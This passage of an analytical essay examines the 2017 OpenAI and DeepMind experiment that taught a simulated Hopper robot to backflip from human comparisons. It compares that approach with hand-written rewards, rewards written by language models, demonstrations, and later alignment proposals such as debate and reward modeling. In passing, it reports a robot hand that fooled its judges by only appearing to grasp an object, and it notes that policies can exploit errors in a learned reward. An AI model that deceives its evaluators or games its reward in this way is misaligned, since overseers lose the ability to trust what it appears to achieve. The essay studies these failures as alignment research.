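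The researchers then added a score for how closely each function's ranking of the attempts agreed with the supplied ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. With this score, participants chose correctly 93 percent of the time. The study was small, and the supplied ranking came from a program that knew the true goal, so it doesn't show how well the score would work with a real person's less consistent judgments. It does suggest that judgments of behaviour can help people write formulas, as well as replace the formulas.

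*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes combining hand-written rewards with human comparisons. A person first lists measurable outcomes, and answers to comparisons then set the weight of each outcome in the total. W. Bradley Knox is an author of this proposal and of all three studies described above, so the evidence that experts write rewards badly comes largely from him and his collaborators.

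A person could apply the second half of this process to the backflip formula. Multiplied out, the formula is a sum of four terms (spin, spin times height, spin times power and spin times backward speed), and the person could set their weights by comparing flips. This might produce a smoother movement, but no choice of weights would directly reward an upright landing, because none of the four terms uses the torso's tilt. Someone would first have to notice that the landing mattered and write a term for it.

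## The argument that people can specify what they cannot write down

A person comparing clips can reward an upright landing without thinking of a term for it, just by preferring the clip in which the robot lands well. The researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind generalised from this difference, arguing that people can give a machine a goal they recognise when they see it, even if they can't write it as a formula. OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

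The researchers wanted to teach goals through human comparisons for safety as well as convenience. OpenAI's post opens with the aim of removing "the need for humans to write goal functions", because even a small mistake in one can lead to dangerous behaviour. Leike and colleagues gave the same reason in DeepMind's post. They added that a person who keeps comparing clips during training can spot and correct unwanted behaviour, whereas fixing a hand-written formula means rewriting it and training again. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues hoped that teaching a task through preferences would eventually be no harder than teaching it with a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

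In this argument, "writing down" a behaviour means writing a reward function for it, which is hard. Anyone can write "do a backflip", and the team did start each new behaviour from a goal in ordinary language.

The argument also doesn't require goals that have no formula, since the learned reward is itself a kind of formula. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a later paper mostly from DeepMind, point out that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. The function rewards the machine every few steps if everything it has done so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Nobody could write out that set, so the proof doesn't help a programmer, but it shows that the obstacle is people's inability to write the function.

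### The steps of the argument

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People can tell a better flip from a worse one.
2. They can't easily write a reward function for a good flip, or demonstrate one.
3. Their comparisons can carry what they recognise into a learned reward, at a cost in time that they can afford.
4. Many of the goals that matter are like the backflip in these ways.

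If all four hold, people can train machines to pursue many important goals by judging behaviour, without writing the goals down.

The backflip is good evidence that a reward learned from comparisons can reflect a person's judgment. With the early endings gone, the program's only information that anyone wanted a flip came from the 900 answers. Christiano and colleagues taught two other new behaviours in the same way. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. In the driving game Enduro, a program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although it made mistakes when the background changed.

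On the standard robot tasks, where the team could measure success, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the written reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program playing Q*bert never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Q*bert and Breakout. Human comparisons can therefore produce a reward that captures some goals, but in 2017 they didn't do so for every goal tested.

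People can almost certainly recognise a good flip, and the result partly confirms this, because the program could not have fitted a reward that led to consistent flips if the answers had been arbitrary. But the team didn't report whether other people would have chosen the same clips. This matters little for a backflip, since most viewers would probably agree that a robot landing on its head has failed. It would matter more for a goal such as good writing, where two careful judges can disagree.

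The argument also holds that non-experts can do the judging. Leike and colleagues wrote that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and gave backflips as an example of what the system could learn this way. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues also lists the backflip among behaviours learned from "a non-expert human". Yet the authors, who were experts, judged all the new behaviours themselves, and the contractors worked only on tasks that already had a written reward or a game score. A contractor could plausibly have taught the backflip too, because the judging needs no knowledge of programming, but the experiment didn't test this.

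The team offered less evidence that people can't easily demonstrate a flip or write a reward function for it. OpenAI published only one reward function, and the team didn't report trying to demonstrate a flip.

The fourth premise, that many important goals are like the backflip, is an extrapolation. No experiment with a single robot could establish it, and the backflip is a favourable case. A 1.5-second clip shows a meaningful part of the movement, everything that makes the flip good or bad is visible, and a failed attempt wastes no materials. Scrambling an egg, one of the paper's own examples, takes minutes, the viewer can't taste the result, and each failure uses up an egg.

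### How strong the claim is

The researchers stated the difficulty of writing a backflip reward in several ways, and some of the wordings claim more than others.

| Where | Wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, preprint | It is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the new behaviours | A hand-written function that produces one of them |
| Christiano and colleagues, conference version | The backflip is one of several "hard-to-specify behaviors" | A good function that someone wrote without much trouble |
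| OpenAI, main text | The backflip is "challenging to specify" | The same |
| OpenAI, footnote | In many cases, feedback conveys a goal "more intuitively and quickly" | Functions that take less time to write and work as well |

OpenAI's footnote contradicts the preprint's wording, taken literally, but not the conference version's, because a goal can be hard to specify even if somebody manages it in two hours.

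The conference version's wording may be milder only to save space, so the difference shouldn't be read as a retreat. That version also condenses many other passages and drops the preprint's list of four requirements, which began with tasks where people can only recognise the behaviour they want. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, used the milder wording too, describing the work in issue *#62* of his newsletter Import AI as training robots and game-playing programs to do things "hard to specify via traditional objectives".

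Some of the confusion arises because the researchers used "specify" in two senses. When OpenAI called the backflip challenging to specify, it meant challenging to write as a function. The footnote then proposes that human feedback could let people "specify a specific goal", meaning get the goal across by any means. Only in this broader sense can people specify something they cannot write down. DeepMind's post also uses both senses. It first describes the method as removing the need for a person to specify a goal in advance, and later describes the method's ultimate purpose as letting people specify a goal that the environment doesn't contain.

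Given the footnote, the backflip supports a claim about quality and effort, but it doesn't show that the goal was impossible to write down. Judging took about an hour less than writing the reward, which cut the person's time by roughly half.

The saving is only an hour, and it leaves out the work of building the comparison system, which surely took far longer than either making the comparisons or writing the reward by hand. But the system is reusable. Christiano and colleagues taught all three new behaviours with the settings they had already used for the standard tasks, while a formula for a backflip is useless for walking on one leg. Someone with many goals to convey could use the same system for all of them, but would have to write a new formula for each. If non-experts can do the judging, the method also reduces the need for experts, which may matter more than saving an hour.

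The quality claim is the more interesting of the two, because a judge who can respond to things a programmer left out of the formula would have an advantage even if it took only ten minutes to write.

### How the press told it

The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* was published on 13 June 2017, the same day as OpenAI's post. It described the Hopper as "a bendy lamp post" and explained that training depends heavily on the judgments of the person comparing clips. More complex tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails, would need more feedback and could become expensive. Dario Amodei told The Register that people might convey more in less time if they could use language or point to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour.

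Amodei also said the results were so far limited to very simple environments. He thought the method could help with tasks whose reward is hard to quantify, such as driving, organising events, writing and providing tech support.

It is hard to write a good reward for driving, one of Amodei's examples, as Knox and colleagues later found when they reviewed published attempts. But people drive, organise events, write and answer support calls every day, so they can demonstrate all four of his tasks. The backflip seemed to need comparisons because it looked difficult both to demonstrate and to write a reward for. For Amodei's tasks, comparisons are justified only if judging gives better results than copying people, or costs less, and the backflip provides no evidence on either point. Writing did become the method's best-known use, after researchers applied it to language models.

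The Verge covered the work on 14 June in *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety*. The article opens with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful machine told only to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. It likens the comparisons to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking whether the next lens is better or worse, and stresses that the person doesn't need to know how to program. It also quotes Markus Wulfmeier, an Oxford robotics researcher who had no part in the work, and Jan Leike of DeepMind, who did. Wulfmeier thought a programmer would be quicker for some simple tasks. Leike said that the method already scaled from simulated robots to more complex Atari games, "which suggests that the system will scale further".

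Leike's inference is reasonable for other games and simulators, and he proposed more varied 3D environments as the next step. The inference is weaker for tasks like organising an event, where a person may have to wait weeks to find out whether a decision was good.

Neither article mentions that OpenAI had also produced a backflip with a hand-written reward function. A third article, Patel's *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion* on the website Inverse, included the comparison but got it wrong. Patel wrote that the Hopper learned an elegant flip in 45 minutes, compared with two hours for an awkward one "using conventional reinforcement learning". The two hours were the time OpenAI spent writing the function, and both robots learned by reinforcement learning, so Patel presented a comparison of ways to state a goal as a comparison of learning speeds.

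### Tasks that people cannot judge unaided

OpenAI had already acknowledged in its post that the method is only as good as the judge's intuition, and had shown a robot hand that fooled its judges by only seeming to grasp an object. In 2018, members of the two teams published three proposals for handling goals too complicated for a person to judge alone. All three cite the 2017 paper, but only one uses the backflip as an example in its introduction.

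*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks directly, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can still judge the result. The paper's example is "a robot doing a backflip in an unnatural action space", where the actions are joint torques. A third kind of task has answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find without help.

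They compare this ordering with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need. In the formulas below, q is a question, H is the judge's verdict, ∃x means "there is an x such that", and ∀y means "for every y".

| How the person supervises | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | H(q) | Labelling an image |
| Judges a program's proposal x | ∃x. H(q, x) | The backflip |
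| Judges proposal x after hearing a second program's objection y | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | A short debate |

Direct answers correspond to the class P, the problems a computer can solve quickly. Judged proposals correspond to NP, the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take far longer. Each further round of objections corresponds to a larger class.

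In the paper's example debate, someone asks where to go on holiday. One program proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to think of the passport problem, only judge it once a program raises it. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing programs chose the pixels.

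This scheme would use the 2017 method to save human time, with a learned reward judging most of the debates in the person's place.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei also begin from "hard-to-specify objectives". They give driving "well" as an example of a task that people can judge and designing a transit system as one beyond human judgment. They propose that a person break a hard question into easier ones, have copies of the current program answer those, and combine the answers. The program then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

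"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" tested the idea of splitting questions into easier ones on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The program learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But another program did the splitting instead of people, and the paper states that the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real tasks this way.

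*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turns the approach behind the backflip into a general research programme. The learned reward specifies what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

In their 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues name an exception to their second assumption, that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If a task ends in a yes or a no, checking the answer can be as hard as working it out. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the person also asks for an explanation. They propose training assistants to help with tasks that people can't evaluate unaided, using the same method on simpler tasks first. A person judging a machine-written fantasy novel, for example,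 could rely on programs already trained this way to summarise the plot and check the grammar.

The paper supports the claim that evaluation is easier by appealing to intuition, to the experience of peer reviewers, who can assess research they might have struggled to produce, and to the comparison with P and NP. It doesn't use the backflip to support this claim. Instead, it cites the 2017 experiments as evidence that a policy can learn from a learned reward without exploiting its errors. It does so cautiously, describing such exploitation as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

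OpenAI's 2017 footnote compared judging a flip with writing a reward for it, whereas the 2018 papers mostly compare judging a result with producing it. OpenAI's hand-written function doesn't count against the newer claim that judging is easier than producing, because writing a formula for a flip is not the same as performing one. But the newer claim is also no reason to think that judging a flip is easier than writing a reward for it.

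*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives an example from NP, the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking one is easy, and so is writing a short program to do it. That program could serve as the reward function, so no person would need to compare anything. Every problem in NP has a checking program of this kind. OpenAI and DeepMind had no such program for a good backflip, so they asked a person to judge the Hopper.

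## The objection that the goal could be written or shown

Markus Wulfmeier, an Oxford robotics researcher, objected in *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety* that a programmer could define the goal of some simple tasks more quickly than a person could teach it by comparing clips. He still called the work "a small step in the right direction" and thought it was becoming more important to make human supervision effective.

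By OpenAI's figures, judging clips of the backflip took less time than writing a reward function for it, so the backflip wasn't a simple task to specify by hand. But the same team wrote the function and developed the comparison method, and a fairer test would use the best reward anyone has written for a flip. The 2017 argument also depends on flips being hard to demonstrate, and researchers have since taught robots to flip both from written rewards and from demonstrations.

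### A reward with stages

In a backflip, the robot should crouch, spin as fast as it can, then stop. OpenAI's formula applied one rule throughout, so it rewarded spin even when the robot should have been landing. In *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) divided the movement into five stages and wrote separate rewards for each. They used the Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors.

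| Stage | Begins when | Torso height | Torso movement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | the attempt starts | close to 0.35 m | as little as possible | upright |
| Sit | the command to flip arrives | close to 0.2 m | as little as possible | upright |
| Jump | the torso drops below 0.25 m | high | fast backward spin | no sideways tilt |
| Air | all feet have left the ground | high | fast backward spin | no sideways tilt |
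| Land | a foot touches the ground again | close to 0.35 m | as little as possible | upright |

The stages give the reward function a simple memory. It can be hard to tell from a single moment's readings whether a robot is about to jump or has just landed, but here a rule tracks which stage the robot has reached. Spin, the main term in OpenAI's formula, earns reward only during the jump and air stages. After landing, the robot loses reward if it tips over or sinks, whereas collapsing previously carried no penalty.

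Two more terms apply in every stage. One penalises large torques, and the other penalises joint angles far from the robot's default pose. Kim and colleagues included them to make the motion look natural, so they were trying to write down some of the style that OpenAI's function left out.

They treated safety requirements as limits, separate from the rewards. One limit allows the robot's body to touch the ground only about 2.5 percent of the time. Others cover the position, speed and torque of the joints, and one requires the robot to push off with its rear legs. The training algorithm estimates the long-run value of each reward separately, then rescales these values within each stage before combining them. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out how many metres of height are worth one radian per second of spin.

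With this method, the Go1 did a backflip in the real world, and the H1, a humanoid robot with 19 motors, did one in simulation. Kim and colleagues also added the same terms into a single reward and trained the Go1 on it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO. In five training runs, the robot spent most of its time in the sit stage and didn't learn to flip. It also failed when they kept the limits separate but added up the rewards. Both sums used the weights from the successful method's training without further tuning, so other weights might have worked. Still, a designer can apparently list all the right terms without getting a robot that flips.

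Writing these rewards was a much bigger job than writing OpenAI's six lines. There are five reward terms for each of five stages, five limits, and the rules for moving between stages, which the researchers set by hand. Kim and colleagues don't say how long this took. Their work shows that someone can write a reward for a good flip, but not that writing one is quicker than judging clips for an hour.

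A much shorter function has also worked. Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, needed a robot that could already flip in simulation, as a source of examples. They trained it with a single task term:

reward = 5 × angle turned in the air, paid only on landing

Under this rule, the four-legged robot, Solo 8, earns nothing for rolling along the floor and is rewarded only after it comes down. Attempts ended if its torso hit the ground. The rule still doesn't specify how the flip should look, and it rewards a second flip just as it does the first.

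A robot that moves at random almost never earns this reward, but Li and colleagues could still use it because they ran 4,096 simulated robots at once. With their settings, a two-hour training run covers about 2,700 hours of practice, nearly 40 times as much as OpenAI's Hopper had. So rewards for flips have become easier to write since 2017 partly because simulated practice now takes less time.

*Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023) similarly gave the backflip reward only at the end of an attempt, on the grounds that rewarding every moment might lead to unwanted behaviour. Other researchers still write stages by hand. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity* (2026) divides a jump into stance, launch, flight, landing and recovery. It rewards launch speed on two curves, a broad one that gives some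 credit to poor attempts and a narrow one that rewards precision.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, language models have also been able to write reward functions. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a sentence describing the goal and a Python description of the robot and its sensor readings. GPT-4 then wrote a reward function. If the code failed to run, their program sent the error message back to GPT-4 for correction, which cut the error rate from 10 percent to nearly zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then used the reward function to train a policy.

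One of the robots, the Hopper, landed all 100 of its attempted backflips and 99 of its 100 attempted front flips. In these tests, GPT-4 had not seen any example rewards for other tasks, and nobody had revised its code in response to the robot's behaviour.

In 2023, a language model could turn a plain instruction into a reward function for the same trick on the same simulated robot, a task that required a programmer in 2017. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a backflip is hard to specify.

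These results call for some caution because the success rates count flips but don't measure elegance, and Xie and colleagues didn't compare their Hopper with one trained on human comparisons. GPT-4's training data may also have included OpenAI's backflip function, which had been public since 2017.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, reduced that risk by using benchmarks released around or after GPT-4's training data cutoff. They also added a search, in which GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and a task description, then wrote 16 reward functions. The program trained a policy on each, scored the policies, and returned the best function to GPT-4 with a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 variations on that function. Each search lasted five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per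 task.

*Eureka* compares its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. It reports that its rewards did better on 83 percent of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results its rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the settings to suit them.

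The search needs a program, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function, to score each trained policy. For most of the tasks, this program records only whether the robot succeeded. A written goal like this can be a correct test of success and still be a very poor reward to learn from. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose goal is to run as fast as possible. When forward speed, the measure of success, was the only reward, Ant reached a speed of 0.14, compared with 6.75 when it learned from a reward written by human experts.

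Writing a reward therefore involves two jobs, saying what counts as success and turning that into a reward a robot can learn from. *Eureka* automates the second job, while the human comparisons of 2017 did both at once.

By August 2026, the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) was describing *Eureka* as the "canonical instance" of its approach. Newer work has improved the search and shown how much the results depend on it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for walking, and nobody revised it after seeing the results. The model chose the right quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a way that penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and rewarded the robot for not walking at all. Booth and colleagues found with their grid world that people make this kind of mistake too.

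Gao and colleagues replaced *Eureka*'s search, which keeps only the best reward function from each round, with a tree that keeps all of them. The program can return to a promising earlier function, combine terms from several good ones, or try one unlike any before it. They compared the two methods on seven tasks, with 80 candidate rewards each. On their scale, 0 is the result of training directly on the measure of success and 1 is the result of training on the experts' reward.

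| Language model | *Eureka* | *RF-Agent* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 |

The averages exaggerate the lead over human experts. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the experts' reward did hardly better than training on the measure of success, so any improvement looks enormous on this scale. Without this task, the GPT-4o averages fall to about 1.19 for *Eureka* and 1.34 for *RF-Agent*. With the smaller model, *Eureka* got less than half the human success rate on several two-handed tasks, such as stacking blocks. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less searching.

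Neither the 29 tasks nor the tasks in *RF-Agent* included a backflip. The results on those tasks show that when a program can check the outcome, language models can often write rewards as well as experts.

### Showing the robot a flip

Less than a year after OpenAI's announcement, *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) described simulated characters trained to perform flips by imitating motion-capture recordings of people. The reward at each moment depends on how close the character's pose is to the recorded pose. The policy also receives a clock signal showing how far through the recording it should be. The programmer has to write a rule for comparing poses, but the same rule works for a cartwheel or a kick, and the recording defines the goal.

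Recordings of people suit a humanoid character much better than a Hopper. Li and colleagues avoided this mismatch with Solo 8, a robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. A person carried the robot through a backflip by hand with its motors off.

They recorded this 20 times. Each recording has 60 frames, so together they probably come to less than half a minute of movement. They kept only the torso's speed in each direction, how fast it was turning, its orientation to gravity and its height. The recordings leave out the legs, which hung loose while the person carried the robot.

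A neural network called a discriminator then learned to give high scores to movements from the recordings and low scores to movements from the policy. Its score was the policy's main reward. As the policy improved, the discriminator had to detect smaller differences between the two. Li and colleagues trained this network on examples of the movement, whereas the 2017 team had trained theirs on choices between attempts.

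The policy had to learn the leg movements itself, and the real Solo 8 performed the backflip. Li and colleagues measured how far its torso's path was from the recordings after allowing for differences in timing. The distance was 504 on the real robot and 477 in simulation, compared with 878 for a robot that stood still. An earlier type of discriminator gave a distance of 814 and didn't produce a flip.

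Li and colleagues also used the recordings, with 0.25 metres added to the heights, to train ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, and it learned to backflip in simulation. This weakens the 2017 paper's point that it is hard to demonstrate movements for robots with unusual bodies, at least when the path of the torso captures most of the goal. A person can't pick up a simulated Hopper, but Li and colleagues suggest that a person could carry another object through the movement instead.

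Even with a demonstration of the flip, Li and colleagues still wrote penalties by hand for jerky movements and large torques, and adjusted them for the real robot. They also searched for suitable values of four training settings for each task. The robot tended to flip repeatedly, so to get a single flip they in effect wrote a landing stage by hand, giving the policy a signal when it had finished a flip and a reward for standing still afterwards.

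In simulation, the robot trained on their one-line reward scored 0.77 on that reward, while robots that learned from its demonstrations scored 0.36 or less. This comparison favours the first robot because it was trained on the same reward used to score the flips.

Researchers have begun to use language models to combine writing a goal with showing it. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model received expert demonstrations but no description of the task, and wrote a reward function that explained them. A person could then read and correct that function, which is much harder when the reward function is a neural network.

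### A flip that written rewards missed

Comparisons may still be useful when written rewards fail, even if written rewards and demonstrations can both produce backflips. Jian, Wei and colleagues report in *LAPP* that they trained a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, to do a backflip that rewards written by people and by language models had failed to produce.

Their method closely followed the one from 2017, except that a language model, GPT-4o mini, made the comparisons. It received pairs of short recordings as lists of numbers and chose the better one in each pair. Unlike the 2017 version, the learned reward could depend on previous moments, and the program kept refitting it to recent attempts only. Early in training, GPT-4o mini could therefore prefer a robot that stood up to one that lay down, and it could apply a stricter standard later.

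All the methods in the table had the same help. The robot first learned to jump, began some attempts in mid-air, and practised at a reduced weight. It had its full weight in testing.

| How the robot learned | Average maximum rotation |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward alone | 49.0° |
| Best reward found by *Eureka* | 52.8° |
| Hand-written reward plus comparisons | 360° |
| The same, but the learned reward sees only one moment | 57.2° |
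| The same, but fitted to attempts from all of training | 39.6° |

The first and third rows are a good controlled test because they use the same hand-written reward and settings and differ only in whether comparisons were added. With the comparisons, the robot flipped instead of rocking its body. But the last two rows show that comparisons helped only when the learned reward had a memory and used recent attempts. The 2017 version had neither, although it was enough for the much simpler Hopper.

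Jian and colleagues claim that the backflip "was previously not feasible" with rewards designed by humans or language models, but their own paper describes how Kim and colleagues had already solved the quadruped backflip with five hand-written stages. They object to that method because it takes expert work. The journal version, *LAPP* (Jian, 2025), claims more narrowly that such flips are out of reach for "standard" rewards of either kind. That is more accurate, although the one-line reward that produced a flip on Solo 8 in 2022 was about as standard as a reward can be. Solo 8 is a different robot, so the same line might not have worked for the Go2, but its success shows that the failure of one reward function is little evidence that another will fail.

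*LAPP* supports only part of the 2017 argument. It shows that comparisons can carry information a particular written reward lacks. But nobody taught the robot that flip by recognising it on sight. Jian and colleagues described the desired behaviour in words, listed criteria for judging it, and put the main aims of the hand-written reward into the instructions. GPT-4o mini applied those instructions to numbers rather than video. People had written the goal in English, and the comparisons turned it into something the robot could learn from.

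A full training run cost only $2.50 to $3 in language model fees, less than half the cost of an hour of human judging at the US minimum wage. The *Eureka* search also cost about $3, although it required 80 training runs as well.

### Who decides that a flip has succeeded

Xie and colleagues had no program that could recognise a good Hopper flip, so they watched videos of the attempts and agreed on which ones had succeeded. The perfect score for GPT-4's backflip reward is therefore a human judgment. They cite the 2017 paper as a precedent for judging this way.

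People can also use such judgments to improve the reward. *Text2Reward* lets a user watch the trained robot and describe what is wrong with it. In one test, the Ant robot was told to lie down and lay in a position the user didn't want. The user replied that its torso should be the other way up, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the retrained robot lay as the user wanted. In a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent when GPT-4 started from a good first draft, but comments helped less when the first draft was poor. The users in these tests were the researchers, although they saw only the videos and a graph of the training.

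*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) brings this closer to the original method. A language model writes a set of reward functions, people give feedback on videos of the results, and the model uses their preferences to write the next set. People still compare behaviour, but they compare policies that have finished training, and their answers help select a reward function. In 2017, the answers helped fit one.

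A search like *Eureka*'s takes much less human judgment. Suppose a person watched all 16 robots in each round and picked the best. Each choice would carry at most 4 bits of information (2⁴ is 16), so five rounds would carry at most 20 bits, compared with at most 900 for the answers that trained the Hopper. The language model already encodes roughly what a backflip is, so the person only has to correct it. However, every candidate requires a full training run.

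For the coarse goal, even that much judging may be unnecessary. Kim and colleagues define a backflip as a full backward turn in the air without touching the ground, followed by a landing on the feet in the starting pose. A program can check every part of that in a simulator, and an automatic search could use the check as its fitness function. On this definition, Wulfmeier's programmer wins, because they only have to write a few lines of code for the test.

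The inelegant flip produced by OpenAI's hand-written reward might well have passed a test like this, or failed only on the landing, since a clumsy robot can turn 360 degrees and land on its feet. To replace the person completely, a programmer would also have to write a test for elegance. The penalties for large torques and unusual poses are attempts at one, but somebody still has to watch the robot to see whether they worked.

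## What made the learned backflip look better

OpenAI's researchers watched both robots and preferred the backflip learned from human comparisons. They may well have been right, but the robots differed in more than the source of their reward, so several things could explain why that flip looked better.

### Two robots and two animations

As an experiment, the contrast held very little constant.

| | Learned reward | Hand-written reward |
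|---|---|---|
| Robot | Hopper | Hopper |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO, with a bonus for varied actions | Unknown |
| Scale of the reward | Standard deviation of 1 | Unknown |
| Practice | About 70 hours | Unknown |
| Human time | Under an hour | Two hours |
| Number of robots trained | Unknown | Unknown |
| Published evidence | A video, an animation and four stills | One animation |

If the robot with the hand-written reward had practised for only a few hours, its flip could have looked clumsy under almost any reward.

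The researchers who judged the learned backflip more elegant had trained both robots, and OpenAI gave no score to support their judgment. They had also compared the training clips themselves, so one robot had been trained to match their own idea of a good backflip. They were likely to prefer that robot even if a stranger would have liked both equally. They also knew which robot was which.

Outside experts never assessed the contrast. It appears only in the footnote to the announcement, and none of the three conference reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues mentions a backflip.

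The two backflips probably looked different. The hand-written formula gives no reward for landing upright, and the robot trained on human comparisons repeatedly landed upright, though the reason it did so is harder to explain.

### What the judge could add

The simplest explanation is that the judge knew things about a good flip that the formula left out. The standard robot tasks can help test whether human judgment improves on a written reward, because the team could compare human answers with answers from a program that knew the reward. Human answers usually led to slightly worse results. Christiano and colleagues found that each human answer was 50% to 100% as useful as a program's answer, depending on the task.

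Ant, the four-legged robot, was the exception, and did much better with human answers than with the program's. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright, then those in which its centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only as a tiebreaker. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less, possibly because the reward added it to the other terms. Ant could therefore make up for bad posture with speed, while the instructions put posture first.

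The Ant result shows that people can supply a better reward than the one a programmer wrote. The researchers had described the improvement in one sentence of the instructions, so the result doesn't show that it was impossible to write down. It also comes from only one training run with human answers.

Missing terms may not be the only reason the hand-written flip looked clumsy. The formula also included a motor-power term, which favours forceful movements that a person watching a video would have had no reason to reward. Training another robot without that term would test this explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report trying it.

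The learned reward probably had no more information about the robot than the formula did. If its inputs were the Hopper's usual readings and torques, both functions scored each moment from the same fourteen numbers. A conference reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one on the standard tasks. The backflip had no true reward, but the team could have compared its learned reward with OpenAI's formula, moment by moment, to see where the judge had disagreed with it. Christiano and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

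A judge also sees the order of events, which a reward that scores single moments can't fully use. The experiments in *Preference Transformer* give some idea of how much this matters. The researchers answered comparisons themselves and also had a program that knew each task's reward answer them. They then fitted three kinds of learned reward to each set of answers and trained robots with each one. In the table, a robot that moves at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

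| What the learned reward can use | Maze: human answers | Maze: program's answers | Hopping and walking: human answers | Hopping and walking: program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moment at a time | 20.2 | 26.3 | 62.4 | 79.6 |
| Earlier moments as well | 24.3 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 85.6 |
| Earlier moments, with more weight on some than others | 49.4 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 80.1 |

The two simpler kinds of reward did worse with human answers than with the program's. The most flexible kind did about equally well with either, so the human answers did convey the goal, but the simpler rewards couldn't represent how people had judged it. In one pair of clips, the Ant robot had flipped onto its back near the goal of the maze in one and was still on its feet in the other. The program ranked the first clip higher because the robot was closer to the goal, while a person preferred the second. Scores varied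 a lot between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

The clearest case is the double backflip, which the Hopper failed to learn from a moment-by-moment reward. The same researchers also trained a triple backflip. The Hopper couldn't have learned either from the 2017 reward, however well the judge understood the goal. That reward could, however, capture qualities visible at a single moment, such as an upright torso while the foot is on the ground.

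A drone study measured the gap between written rewards and human taste more directly. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained small four-rotor drones to fly stunts such as the powerloop, a loop in a vertical plane. A hand-written reward for the powerloop agreed with human judgment on only 60.7 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

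This supports the view that formulas miss much of what people look for in acrobatics, but it is hard to say how much of the 39.3 percent disagreement is due to the formula without knowing how consistent human judgments are. Two people might agree with each other only 70 percent of the time, or one person might give different answers on different days, especially when two flights are almost equally good. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, an earlier version of the paper, a single annotator gave the human feedback.

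Merk and colleagues also report that their method for learning from comparisons reached 88.4 percent of the performance of a drone trained directly on the hand-written reward, while an earlier method reached 55.2 percent. They used that reward both to answer the 1,000 comparisons automatically and to measure performance, so the percentages show how well comparisons can recover a formula, not how good the flying looks. In a separate test, the annotator answered 1,000 comparisons, and a real drone flew the stunt learned from those answers.

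### Feedback that continued through training

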